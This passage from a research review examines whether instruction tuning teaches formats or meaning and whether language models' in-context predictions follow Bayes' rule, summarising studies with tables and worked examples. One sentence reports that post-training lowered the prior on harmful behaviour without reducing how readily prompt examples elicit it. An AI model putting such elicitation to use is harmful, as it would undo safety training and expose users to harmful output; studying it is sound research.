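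Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that each target score has its own complexity. A model may need half a kilobyte to get 72% of problems right and vastly more to get 95% right, and needing so little to reach 72% would still show that it had learned a lot in pretraining. This reasonably defends their version of the hypothesis, but it gives up part of the original, which held that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. In their own experiments, no program they tried brought the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% in mathematics, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. Either the later training added something substantial, or a better program for the pretrained model exists and they didn't find it.

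Reasoning is the most disputed case. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after finding that retraining only a model's output layer wasn't enough for good performance on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this restriction arbitrary. When they repeated the method, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others they had found, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the knowledge was already in the model.

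Reinforcement learning could add skills that imitating a thousand answers does not, because it rewards a model's own attempts over many rounds. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a base model gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete the proof once in ten billion attempts. If rewards for partial progress raised the chance of each step to 0.9, the proof would succeed about 35% of the time. A base model gives almost every text some probability, so if defenders of the access view counted that as already having the ability to write the proof, they would have to credit the model with every other ability too.

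Task complexity offers a better test. Identifying one success among ten billion attempts takes only about 33 bits, but a program has to work on problems it has never seen, so it needs a general method for finding successful attempts and can't just store them. If a short program could do this with a base model, the claim that reinforcement learning only provides access would be plausible. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite encouraging work, including *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) as an example of good performance without any change to the weights, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small changes can be enough. Their own comparison of checkpoints can't settle the question, because Olmo 3's post-training combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

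Another objection is that base models may already have had a kind of instruction tuning during pretraining. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web since its release in late 2022, and Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining on purpose. If a base model was trained on such text, it is no surprise that a little more training, or three rules, made it answer requests. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo partly because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data, and the results were similar to those for Llama 2. However, OLMo's training text could include conversations that happened to be on the pages its developers collected.

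A stronger reply is that GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT learned to follow instructions with comparatively little further training before there were any ChatGPT conversations to learn from, so chatbot text can't be necessary. Ordinary web pages, such as forums and lists of frequently asked questions, already contain many requests with answers. Chatbot text may still make newer base models more likely to follow a request with an answer, which would leave less for post-training to do. Training two base models that differ only in whether their data includes chatbot conversations would show the size of this effect.

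## Instruction tuning as learning of formats and surface cues

Response-only tuning showed that a model can get better at answering requests even when its tuning data contain no requests. Some researchers suspect more generally that models often respond to a prompt's form and make little use of its meaning. Form includes the layout, the kind of input and the set of possible answers. For instance, when a prompt contains two sentences and asks for "yes" or "no", the question is often whether the second sentence follows from the first. A model that had learned this pattern could answer correctly without using the wording of the question. To test for this, researchers change or remove a prompt's meaning while keeping its form, and see whether the answers change.

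### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, studied prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, each with different text accompanying the two sentences.

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
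| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is the sentiment positive?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | None |

They tuned models of up to 11 billion weights on small sets of labelled examples in each template, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. In every model, irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones. Misleading templates gave mixed results. GPT-3 did about equally well with both kinds. The 3-billion-weight version of T0 did as well with moderately misleading templates but worse with extremely misleading ones. Nearly all the models did much worse with null templates.

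The labelled examples weaken this evidence, because 16 correct answers can show a model what the task is, whatever the template says. Tests without examples are more informative, but only the T0 models did much better than chance on them. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, did better with instructive templates than with any other kind. But it also scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same score as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

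The models did use the meanings of words, but the choice of answer words mattered more than the template. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of the smallest model, ALBERT, by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). For the misleading instructions, they chose items for which the instruction and the original task had opposite answers. One item says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and asks whether "A female rabbit is called a buck" has many similar words. The answer is yes, but the answer to the original task, which asks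 whether the second sentence follows from the first, is no.

People also ignored irrelevant text. When the added text was a complaint about Middle English, they scored 79% on the original task, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. A good score with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model reads differently from a person. However, people generally followed misleading instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the original task anyway. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people but inconsistent. When told to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, it answered every item as if it had been asked whether one followed from the other.

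### Random labels and two readings

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered the examples in a prompt rather than the instruction. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two prediction methods, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts normally had 16 examples, and the researchers replaced each correct label with a random one from the same set, so "The plot drags" might be labeled positive. This lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

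Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Examples that no longer paired inputs with labels worked about as well as no examples, or worse. In one exception to the main result, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a financial sentiment dataset when the labels were random.

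Min and colleagues accept a version of the view that models ignore the mapping from inputs to labels in a prompt's examples and take only the format and subject matter from them. They write that if learning means picking up this mapping, their findings suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. They expect instructions to work the same way, by prompting a model to recover an ability it already has.

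The other reading is that examples help a model locate a task it learned in pretraining. Min and colleagues also mention this, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post by contributors to their paper and to that of Xie and colleagues develops it in Bayesian terms. In this account, the inputs, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the hidden task, and random labels remove only the pairing.

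Random labels can't distinguish between the two readings. Suppose a label is correct with probability 0.9 under the ordinary sentiment task and 0.1 under a reversed task, in which "positive" marks bad reviews. Eight correct and eight wrong labels are equally probable under both tasks, so they don't change the odds between the tasks. Since the reversed task is rare in ordinary text, the model gives the ordinary answers. A model that ignored how reviews and labels were paired would give the same answers.

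Reversing all sixteen labels is a better test. The examples would then favour the reversed task by a factor of 9¹⁶, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. Only a model that used the pairing could change its answers.

### Systematically flipped labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It evidently adopted the reversed mapping in most cases, so models do not always ignore it. Small models changed their answers much less. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, so the flipped labels affected it too but did not fully reverse its answers.

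With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's base PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. But Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest version. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens both the use of words' ordinary meanings and the ability to learn a mapping from inputs to labels, but that it strengthens the first more. Tuned models can still follow flipped labels, as text-davinci-002 did.

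It is still unclear whether small models can learn to reverse labels from examples in a prompt. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were right and 47.4% when they were reversed. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples in a prompt can't change how models of this size interpret labels. But the prompts also told the model to classify each review as positive or negative, which conflicted with the reversed examples. The loss of accuracy in sentiment classification also grew from 5–10 percentage points with one example to more than 40 with eight, so more examples might have reversed the answers.

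Other experiments suggest the same. Bigelow and colleagues found that their model could adopt flipped financial labels but needed substantially more examples than to adopt a persona. This fits the Bayesian reading, in which a task with a very low prior needs more examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion weights learned flipped labels in tasks that test understanding of context.

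### Tuning on stripped definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions used in tuning. The experiments described so far changed prompts for models that were already trained, except that Webson and Pavlick also tuned on their templates. Kung and Peng trained a T5 model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one experiment, they replaced each classification task's definition with a list of its possible answers and deleted the definitions of other tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but gave examples with wrong answers.

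Models tuned on stripped definitions did almost as well on new tasks as models tuned on the originals. Wrong examples also did almost no harm when there were at most 50 training items per task, though correct ones gave a slight advantage from 200 items. Kung and Peng then compared tuning with random guessing among the permitted answers:

| Classification tasks | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 12.78% |
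| Random guess among permitted answers | 42.6% |
| Tuned on one item per task | 43% |
| Tuned on 200 items per task | 52% |

Tuning on one item per task raised the share of answers in a permitted form from 27% to 97%. Almost all the initial gain could therefore come from learning to answer in the right form. Guessing can't produce the later gain of nine points, so that gain needs another explanation.

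This is the strongest evidence that tuning teaches formats, but the design made each kind of information easy to replace with the other. The models with stripped definitions still received two correct examples for each task, and the models with wrong examples still received the full definition. A person could do many of the tasks with either the definition or the examples alone. Kung and Peng also found that wrong examples at test time lowered all three models' scores, especially on analogy tasks, so the tuned models evidently used the content of examples when they needed it.

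### Option labels and garbled instructions

Two studies from October 2025 tested larger and newer models. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. They labelled the same options with numerals, letters or Roman numerals and told the model to respond with only the label.

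| Option labels | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Answers with a permitted label, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.06% | 35.50% | 98.81% |
| A, B, C, D | 42.16% | 22.33% | 51.22% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.62% | 20.17% | 44.12% |

The answer labels are unrelated to the knowledge that the questions test, but changing them lowered scores by up to 30 points on average. Much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, because an answer counted only if it matched the required label exactly, and many models wrote a numeral when the prompt asked for a letter. When the labels on MMLU-Pro were Roman numerals, the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave a permitted one 69% of the time. About 63% of those answers were correct, compared with 50% of its answers when the labels were ordinary numerals. Its lower overall score with Roman numerals is therefore weak evidence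 that it understood the questions less well.

Writing "2" after being told to write a letter is still a failure to follow an instruction, and adding three examples brought no significant improvement. But on MMLU, Qwen's 32-billion-weight model avoided this failure, scoring between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three sets of labels, and OLMo-2-32B's scores were equally steady. Removing the instruction lowered the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy with Roman numerals by 41.6 points, so that model must have relied heavily on it. Lim and Lim ran all the models at reduced numerical precision and used only 5% of the questions for the largest ones, so the exact scores may not carry over to normal use.

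Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four base models on about 123,000 instructions with their responses. They altered some or all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the inputs and responses intact. The table gives MMLU results for three of the models, where "Altered" means every instruction was altered.

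| Model and test prompts | Untuned | Tuned on original instructions | Tuned on altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, altered | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 65.8% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 60.8% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 75.8% | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, altered | 68.5% | 71.4% | 72.8% |

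Models trained on garbled instructions did at least as well as models trained on clean ones. For the two smaller models, however, tuning added almost nothing to the MMLU score, so the test could hardly show whether the instructions mattered. Most alterations also left the request recognisable. For example, "Translate sentence French" is enough to identify the task, especially beside an English sentence and its French translation.

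The meaning of instructions still mattered when Alajrami and colleagues tested the tuned models. On a question about which of two phrases had the correct adjective order, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly when the instruction lacked only minor words. It answered wrongly when the instruction lacked "sentence" and "order", or when "following" replaced "correct". These are isolated examples with different answer options, so they illustrate a possible effect of meaning but are a poor measure of it.

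### What a benchmark score can show

A model's score can change greatly without any change in what it understands. On Kung and Peng's classification tasks, T0 scored 34.0%, worse than random guessing, partly because only 65% of its answers had a permitted form. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted answer, the same model scored 51.3%. A developer who got that gain by tuning might credit it to better understanding of instructions. Benchmark gains are thus weak evidence of understanding unless researchers also measure how much of the gain comes from the form of the answers.

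Models may still use the content of instructions. Task definitions mattered more in open-ended tasks, which leave less room for guessing. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions of such tasks at test time, the score of Alpaca, a tuned model with 7 billion weights, fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. In classification, where the stripped definition still listed the possible answers, its score fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%.

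It is unclear how far these effects persist in the strongest models of 2026. The two studies from October 2025 used only open models with at most 72 billion weights, and Lim and Lim note that proprietary systems have followed instructions better. An informative new test would need prompts whose form and content call for different answers, like the question about the rabbits. On ordinary benchmarks, form and content usually call for the same answer, so a model that used only the form could score as well as one that used the content.

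## Do language models' predictions obey Bayes' rule?

If a model treats a prompt as evidence about a task or a character, Bayes' rule should predict how much that evidence changes the model's forecasts. For example, it should predict how much seeing ten coin flips changes the model's forecast of the eleventh. Researchers have tested such predictions, mostly on problems simple enough that they can calculate the ideal answer.

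Their conclusions conflict partly because "Bayesian" has three senses. In the behavioural sense, a model is Bayesian if its predictions change with new evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the formal sense, its predictions must satisfy conditions that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind meets exactly. In the mechanistic sense, the network must represent how probable each hypothesis is, update those probabilities and use them to choose an answer.

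A predictor can be Bayesian in the formal sense, meaning that its predictions match those of Bayes' rule, without being Bayesian in the mechanistic sense, meaning that it makes them by updating the probabilities of hypotheses. For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, a Bayesian who began by considering every bias of the coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 8/12 on the next flip. A program that computes (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) will always make the same predictions, although it contains no hypotheses about the coin. The theorem of Xie and colleagues is about only the outputs of an ideal predictor, not how it computes them.

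### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the formal claim by checking whether a model's forecasts drift when it reads data it has generated itself. With a coin, the idea works as follows:

1. Show the model 50 flips, of which 15 are heads, and record the probability it gives to heads on the next flip.
2. Let the model generate that flip from its own probabilities, add the result to the prompt, and continue until it has generated 50 flips.
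3. Record the probability it now gives to heads on flip 101.
4. Return to the original 50 flips, repeat the procedure many times, and average the probabilities for flip 101.

The average should equal the probability recorded at the start. The generated flips come from the model and not from the coin, so they contain no new information about the coin. Some sequences will contain many heads and raise the forecast, but others should lower it enough to compensate. This is the martingale property:

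P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

A Bayesian who began with all biases equally likely has this property. After 15 heads in 50 flips, the forecast is 16/52, or about 0.31. The next generated flip is heads with probability 16/52, which raises the forecast to 17/53, and tails with probability 36/52, which lowers it to 16/53. The average is

(16/52)(17/53) + (36/52)(16/53) = 16/52

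Another predictor adds 0.05 to the share of heads so far. Its forecast starts at 0.35, and it generates slightly too many heads. These raise the share, so it generates still more, and by flip 101 its average forecast is about 0.38. Falck and colleagues call this kind of drift introspective hallucination.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor treats an endless series of coin flips as exchangeable if and only if it predicts like a Bayesian who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. Every such predictor has the martingale property, so a model whose predictions drift cannot be one.

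The absence of drift doesn't prove that a predictor is Bayesian. Suppose a predictor of coin flips moves its forecast 10% of the way towards each outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its upward and downward moves cancel on average, so it doesn't drift. But starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads. It gives more weight to recent flips, whereas a Bayesian predictor that assumes the coin's bias is fixed would ignore their order.

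Falck and colleagues checked whether average outcomes changed along the generated sequences, and whether each outcome was as closely related to the next one as to later ones. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model. They tested the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

| Data | Items observed, then generated | Result |
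|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins |
| The same coins | 50, then 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100, then 50 | Clear departures in all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease, described in words | 80, then 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

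They also measured uncertainty by how much the share of heads varied across generated sequences. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve this spread. It shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. This check could also detect the predictor that moves 10% of the way each time, because its uncertainty would never shrink. GPT-3 also did better on the coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because the later models had been instruction-tuned.

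Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and that a model that fails is not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. The second claim is too strong, because a language model's next-token probabilities always define one joint distribution over texts, and its forecasts are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. If a model fails, its distribution doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable. A Bayesian predictor of web pages might not treat them as exchangeable either, because a list of flips on a web page can end or be followed by something else.

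Falck and colleagues partly allow for this by relying mainly on short sequences and making the checks robust to outliers. Short sequences help because a model with a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step will leave it in about 22% of sequences of 25 flips, compared with 63% of sequences of 100. The extra failures on long coin sequences are therefore weak evidence, but the failures with numbers drawn from a bell curve are harder to explain this way.

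Xie and colleagues' theory still holds in a sense, since order matters in their artificial documents too. But its defenders can't answer every failure by assuming a more complicated prior. Any set of next-token probabilities fits some joint distribution, so the formal claim can be tested only if the prior is specified in advance.

### Whether word positions explain the violations

Transformers need position encodings, which mark each token's position, to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that these encodings make predictions depend on the order of examples even when the order is irrelevant. On their account, a model's predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over many orders, but not for any particular order.

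Their experiments support part of this. When they restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, the variance of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions across orders fell by a factor of about 21, with only a small loss of accuracy in its probabilities. The coin-flip forecasts, averaged across orders, were also close to a Bayesian reference, with a KL divergence of 0.011 bits after four flips and 0.002 after 256. With few flips, the forecasts were closer to that reference than to the raw share of heads, which gives tails zero probability after four heads in a row.

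Chlon and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Networks without position encodings, and with an output stage that ignores order, showed no order effects, as their design guaranteed. In networks with encodings, predictions typically varied with order by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Position encodings evidently make order effects possible, but not necessarily large. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) similarly reports that shuffling earlier judgements whose order was irrelevant hardly changed its fine-tuned models' predictions.

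This explanation doesn't account for drift. The original version of the paper by Chlon and colleagues treats the martingale property as equivalent to ignoring the order of the data, but the two coin predictors above show that neither implies the other. The one that adds 0.05 to the share of heads ignores order but drifts, while the one that moves 10% of the way each time depends on order but doesn't drift. The main experiments in the current version measure order effects, so they leave the drift that Falck and colleagues found largely unexplained.

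The current version also concedes that failures of exchangeability refute exact agreement with a Bayesian posterior, and defends the weaker claim that models predict almost as well as a Bayesian would. It therefore supports the behavioural sense and abandons the formal one, at least for a fixed coin or task. Most of this evidence comes from lists of numbers or symbols, which are very unlike requests. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which is somewhat closer to requests, averaging over 16 orders of the examples raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

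### A formula for learning curves

If models are approximately Bayesian, their improvement with more examples should follow a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one. Suppose task m has prior probability ρₘ and gives probability Pₘ to each example in the prompt. After n examples, its posterior weight is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ, so the posterior predictive formula becomes

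p(next example) = Σ ρₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ Pₘⁿ

The derivation assumes that all examples are identical. In practice, Arora and colleagues replace the exponent n with Kn, where K measures how much evidence an example provides, and they treat all the incorrect tasks as one group.

The formula distinguishes between two effects post-training might have. It might lower a task's prior, or it might damage the model's knowledge of the task, which would lower Pₘ, the probability that the task gives to its own examples. As an invented example, suppose a task has a prior of 0.01 and gives its examples a probability of 0.8, the alternatives give them 0.2, and K is 1. The next table shows the probability of the next example in this case and after each kind of change.

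| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prior cut to 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge reduced from 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

A lower prior and reduced knowledge look the same when the prompt has no examples. But a lower prior only delays the behaviour by three or four examples, while reduced knowledge limits it however long the prompt is.

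Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small networks trained on a version of GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues. A logistic curve fitted whole learning curves slightly better than the Bayesian formula did. But when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next-best formula, a power law. The Bayesian formula also recovered the nearly equal priors of the five concepts in the training data.

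They then trained the networks further on just one of the five concepts. A little of this training changed the fitted priors a lot but left the networks' knowledge of each concept mostly intact. With more training, knowledge of the other concepts also declined. Larger networks needed more training before their priors shifted. They also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that post-training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples.

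That conclusion fits the view that post-training mainly changes access to abilities. However, the "prior" is a number chosen to make the curve fit the data, and it measures a belief inside the network only if the formula is right. Other curves with no prior fitted the same data about as well. The formula also assumes that each example adds the same amount of evidence, whereas Bigelow and colleagues had to assume that examples add less in longer prompts. The tests used examples rather than instructions, but the question of what post-training changes applies directly to instructions too.

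### Coins that land on heads too often

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested priors and updating separately. They gave open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. After a series of biased flips, the forecasts moved towards the true bias. Three examples reduced the error considerably, but even a hundred didn't eliminate it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

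To study the updating more closely, they showed the models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that lands heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not fit the models' forecasts. The fit was much better, and for some models almost perfect, with a version that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ after each new flip.

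The fitted values imply that older flips quickly lose their influence, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. The weights of all past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). For Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88, so all past flips together count for about eight flips. For the instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, or about two flips. Instruction tuning also lowered γ for Gemma-2-2B but raised it for Mistral-7B.

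A short memory isn't necessarily irrational here, because the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who expected such changes would also discount old flips. But the discount makes it harder to say that these models update on a fixed task. A predictor of this kind has no average drift, so it would pass the main part of the martingale test.

One of the experiments comes closer to an instruction, though its prompts describe a coin rather than ask for something to be done. Gupta and colleagues told the models how the coin behaves, for example "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The base models gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever percentage the prompt stated. Tuned models did better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. An ideal predictor that trusted the sentence would give it more weight than many flips, so the base models gave far too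 little weight to verbal evidence. Their behaviour at 0% is also hard to reconcile with the theory that models avoid contradicting the prompt.

### Tasks outside the training mixture

A Bayesian learner whose only hypotheses are the tasks in its training data can't learn a new task from a prompt, because evidence can't raise a hypothesis's probability above zero if it starts at zero. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers have this limitation.

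Researchers trained transformers on regression problems that required inferring a hidden linear rule from pairs of numbers, and varied how many rules appeared in training. Below a threshold number of rules, the networks behaved like a Bayesian whose prior covers only the training rules, and they did badly on new ones. Above it, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that can fit any linear rule but penalizes large coefficients. These networks solved new problems that the ideal predictor for the training data would have got wrong.

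Suppose that the rule is y = wx plus noise with variance 1, and that w was always 1 or 2 in training. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), which suggest that w is 5. A Bayesian limited to the training rules concludes that w is almost certainly 2, the nearer of the two. Ridge regression, with a prior variance of 1 for w, instead gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 25/6 ≈ 4.2

Ridge regression is Bayesian if the prior over rules is a bell curve, so "non-Bayesian" in the title means that the networks departed from the optimal predictor for their own training data. This result helps explain how a model can do new tasks, but it weakens theories in which the prior simply reflects how often each task occurs in pretraining. If the network can replace that prior with a broader one, a theory has to predict when it will do so and what the new prior will be. Regression from number pairs is very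 different from following instructions, but both raise the same problem of how a model handles unseen tasks.

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about prompts that combine features never seen together in training. Suppose every training document is either English in lower case or French in capitals. A prompt of English in capitals has probability zero under both hypotheses about the document's type, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no posterior. A network will still produce a continuation, but the training data alone do not determine what it should be.

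In their small-scale experiments, transformers could combine learned parts correctly in such cases. They were also slower than exact Bayesian inference to commit to a single component of the training mixture. This resembles tempered inference, in which evidence counts for less than its full value. For example, raising a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to the power of one half reduces it to 100. Tempering can help when none of the hypotheses is right, but it can't fix an undefined posterior. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, also examines transformers that extend rules to new combinations where inference over the training mixture predicts poorly.

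Pretraining on the web leaves almost nothing with a probability of exactly zero, but training barely constrains tiny probabilities either, so how a network generalises still determines what it does. This evidence comes from artificial prompts, not requests in ordinary language. It is still more directly relevant to unusual instructions than the coin experiments are, because such instructions often combine familiar parts in a new way.

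### Learning what a user wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to an assistant's work. A simulated user asks the model to help choose among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user never states any preferences, but after each recommendation the model learns which flight the user wanted, so its later recommendations should improve. With 624 possible users, Qiu and colleagues could calculate exactly what a Bayesian assistant would recommend.

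That assistant chose the user's preferred flight in 58% of new sets after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would give 33%. Most language models hardly improved. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, while people went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or extending the task to 30 rounds, didn't help much.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three models to imitate either the Bayesian assistant's recommendations or those of an oracle that always recommended the right flight. Each cell gives accuracy after one round and after five.

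| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The Bayesian guesses were better training data than correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. A correct answer in the first round depends on information no assistant could have yet, whereas a Bayesian guess shows what to recommend on the available evidence. The training also made the models better at hotel recommendations and online shopping. So these models could learn to update their predictions about a user, but ordinary pretraining and post-training had not taught them to do it well.

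In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what this training changes inside the models, concentrating on the versions of Gemma 2 9B. They separated a model's beliefs about the user from its policy (the probability it gives to each flight) and from its final choice, because a model might recommend the right flight for the wrong reason, or hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it.

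The model trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When it chose differently, it usually picked the assistant's second choice. Simple classifiers could read beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both trained models, and the beliefs read from the Bayesian-trained model were more accurate.

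To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted the activation pattern for a different preference, such as a liking for low prices. They measured how often the recommendation correctly changed or correctly stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77%, and the other trained model scored 52%, which is close to chance.

They also fed the decoded beliefs into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant by only 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model, to 86%, but by 9 points for the model trained on correct answers, to 78%. That model therefore had useful information that it didn't fully exploit. Giving it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs raised its score on the intervention test from 52% to 61%, so better beliefs alone did not close the gap.

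This partly supports a mechanistic claim, but only about a model trained to imitate Bayesian inference on this task. The original model met none of the study's requirements. Chlon and colleagues offer some evidence from Qwen2.5-7B without special training. Transferring the activations that encode the running count of outcomes restored about 88% of the difference between two forecasts, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. However, using a count doesn't show that the model has a belief about the coin, because the program that adds one and two before dividing also uses a count.

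The flight task is closer to instruction following than any of the coin experiments because it begins with a request in ordinary words. But the model has to infer the user's taste in flights, not the meaning of the request. A model that fails at this could still make good inferences about familiar tasks, since pretraining may contain many translation requests and few records of a stranger's repeated choices.

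### A test on instructions

A direct test would need instructions whose value as evidence is known in advance. Researchers could train a network on artificial documents, as Xie and colleagues did, but include requests in them. Each request would ask the reader to sort or reverse a list, using two invented words chosen independently for that task. Some documents would contain the answer, and others would continue with another request.

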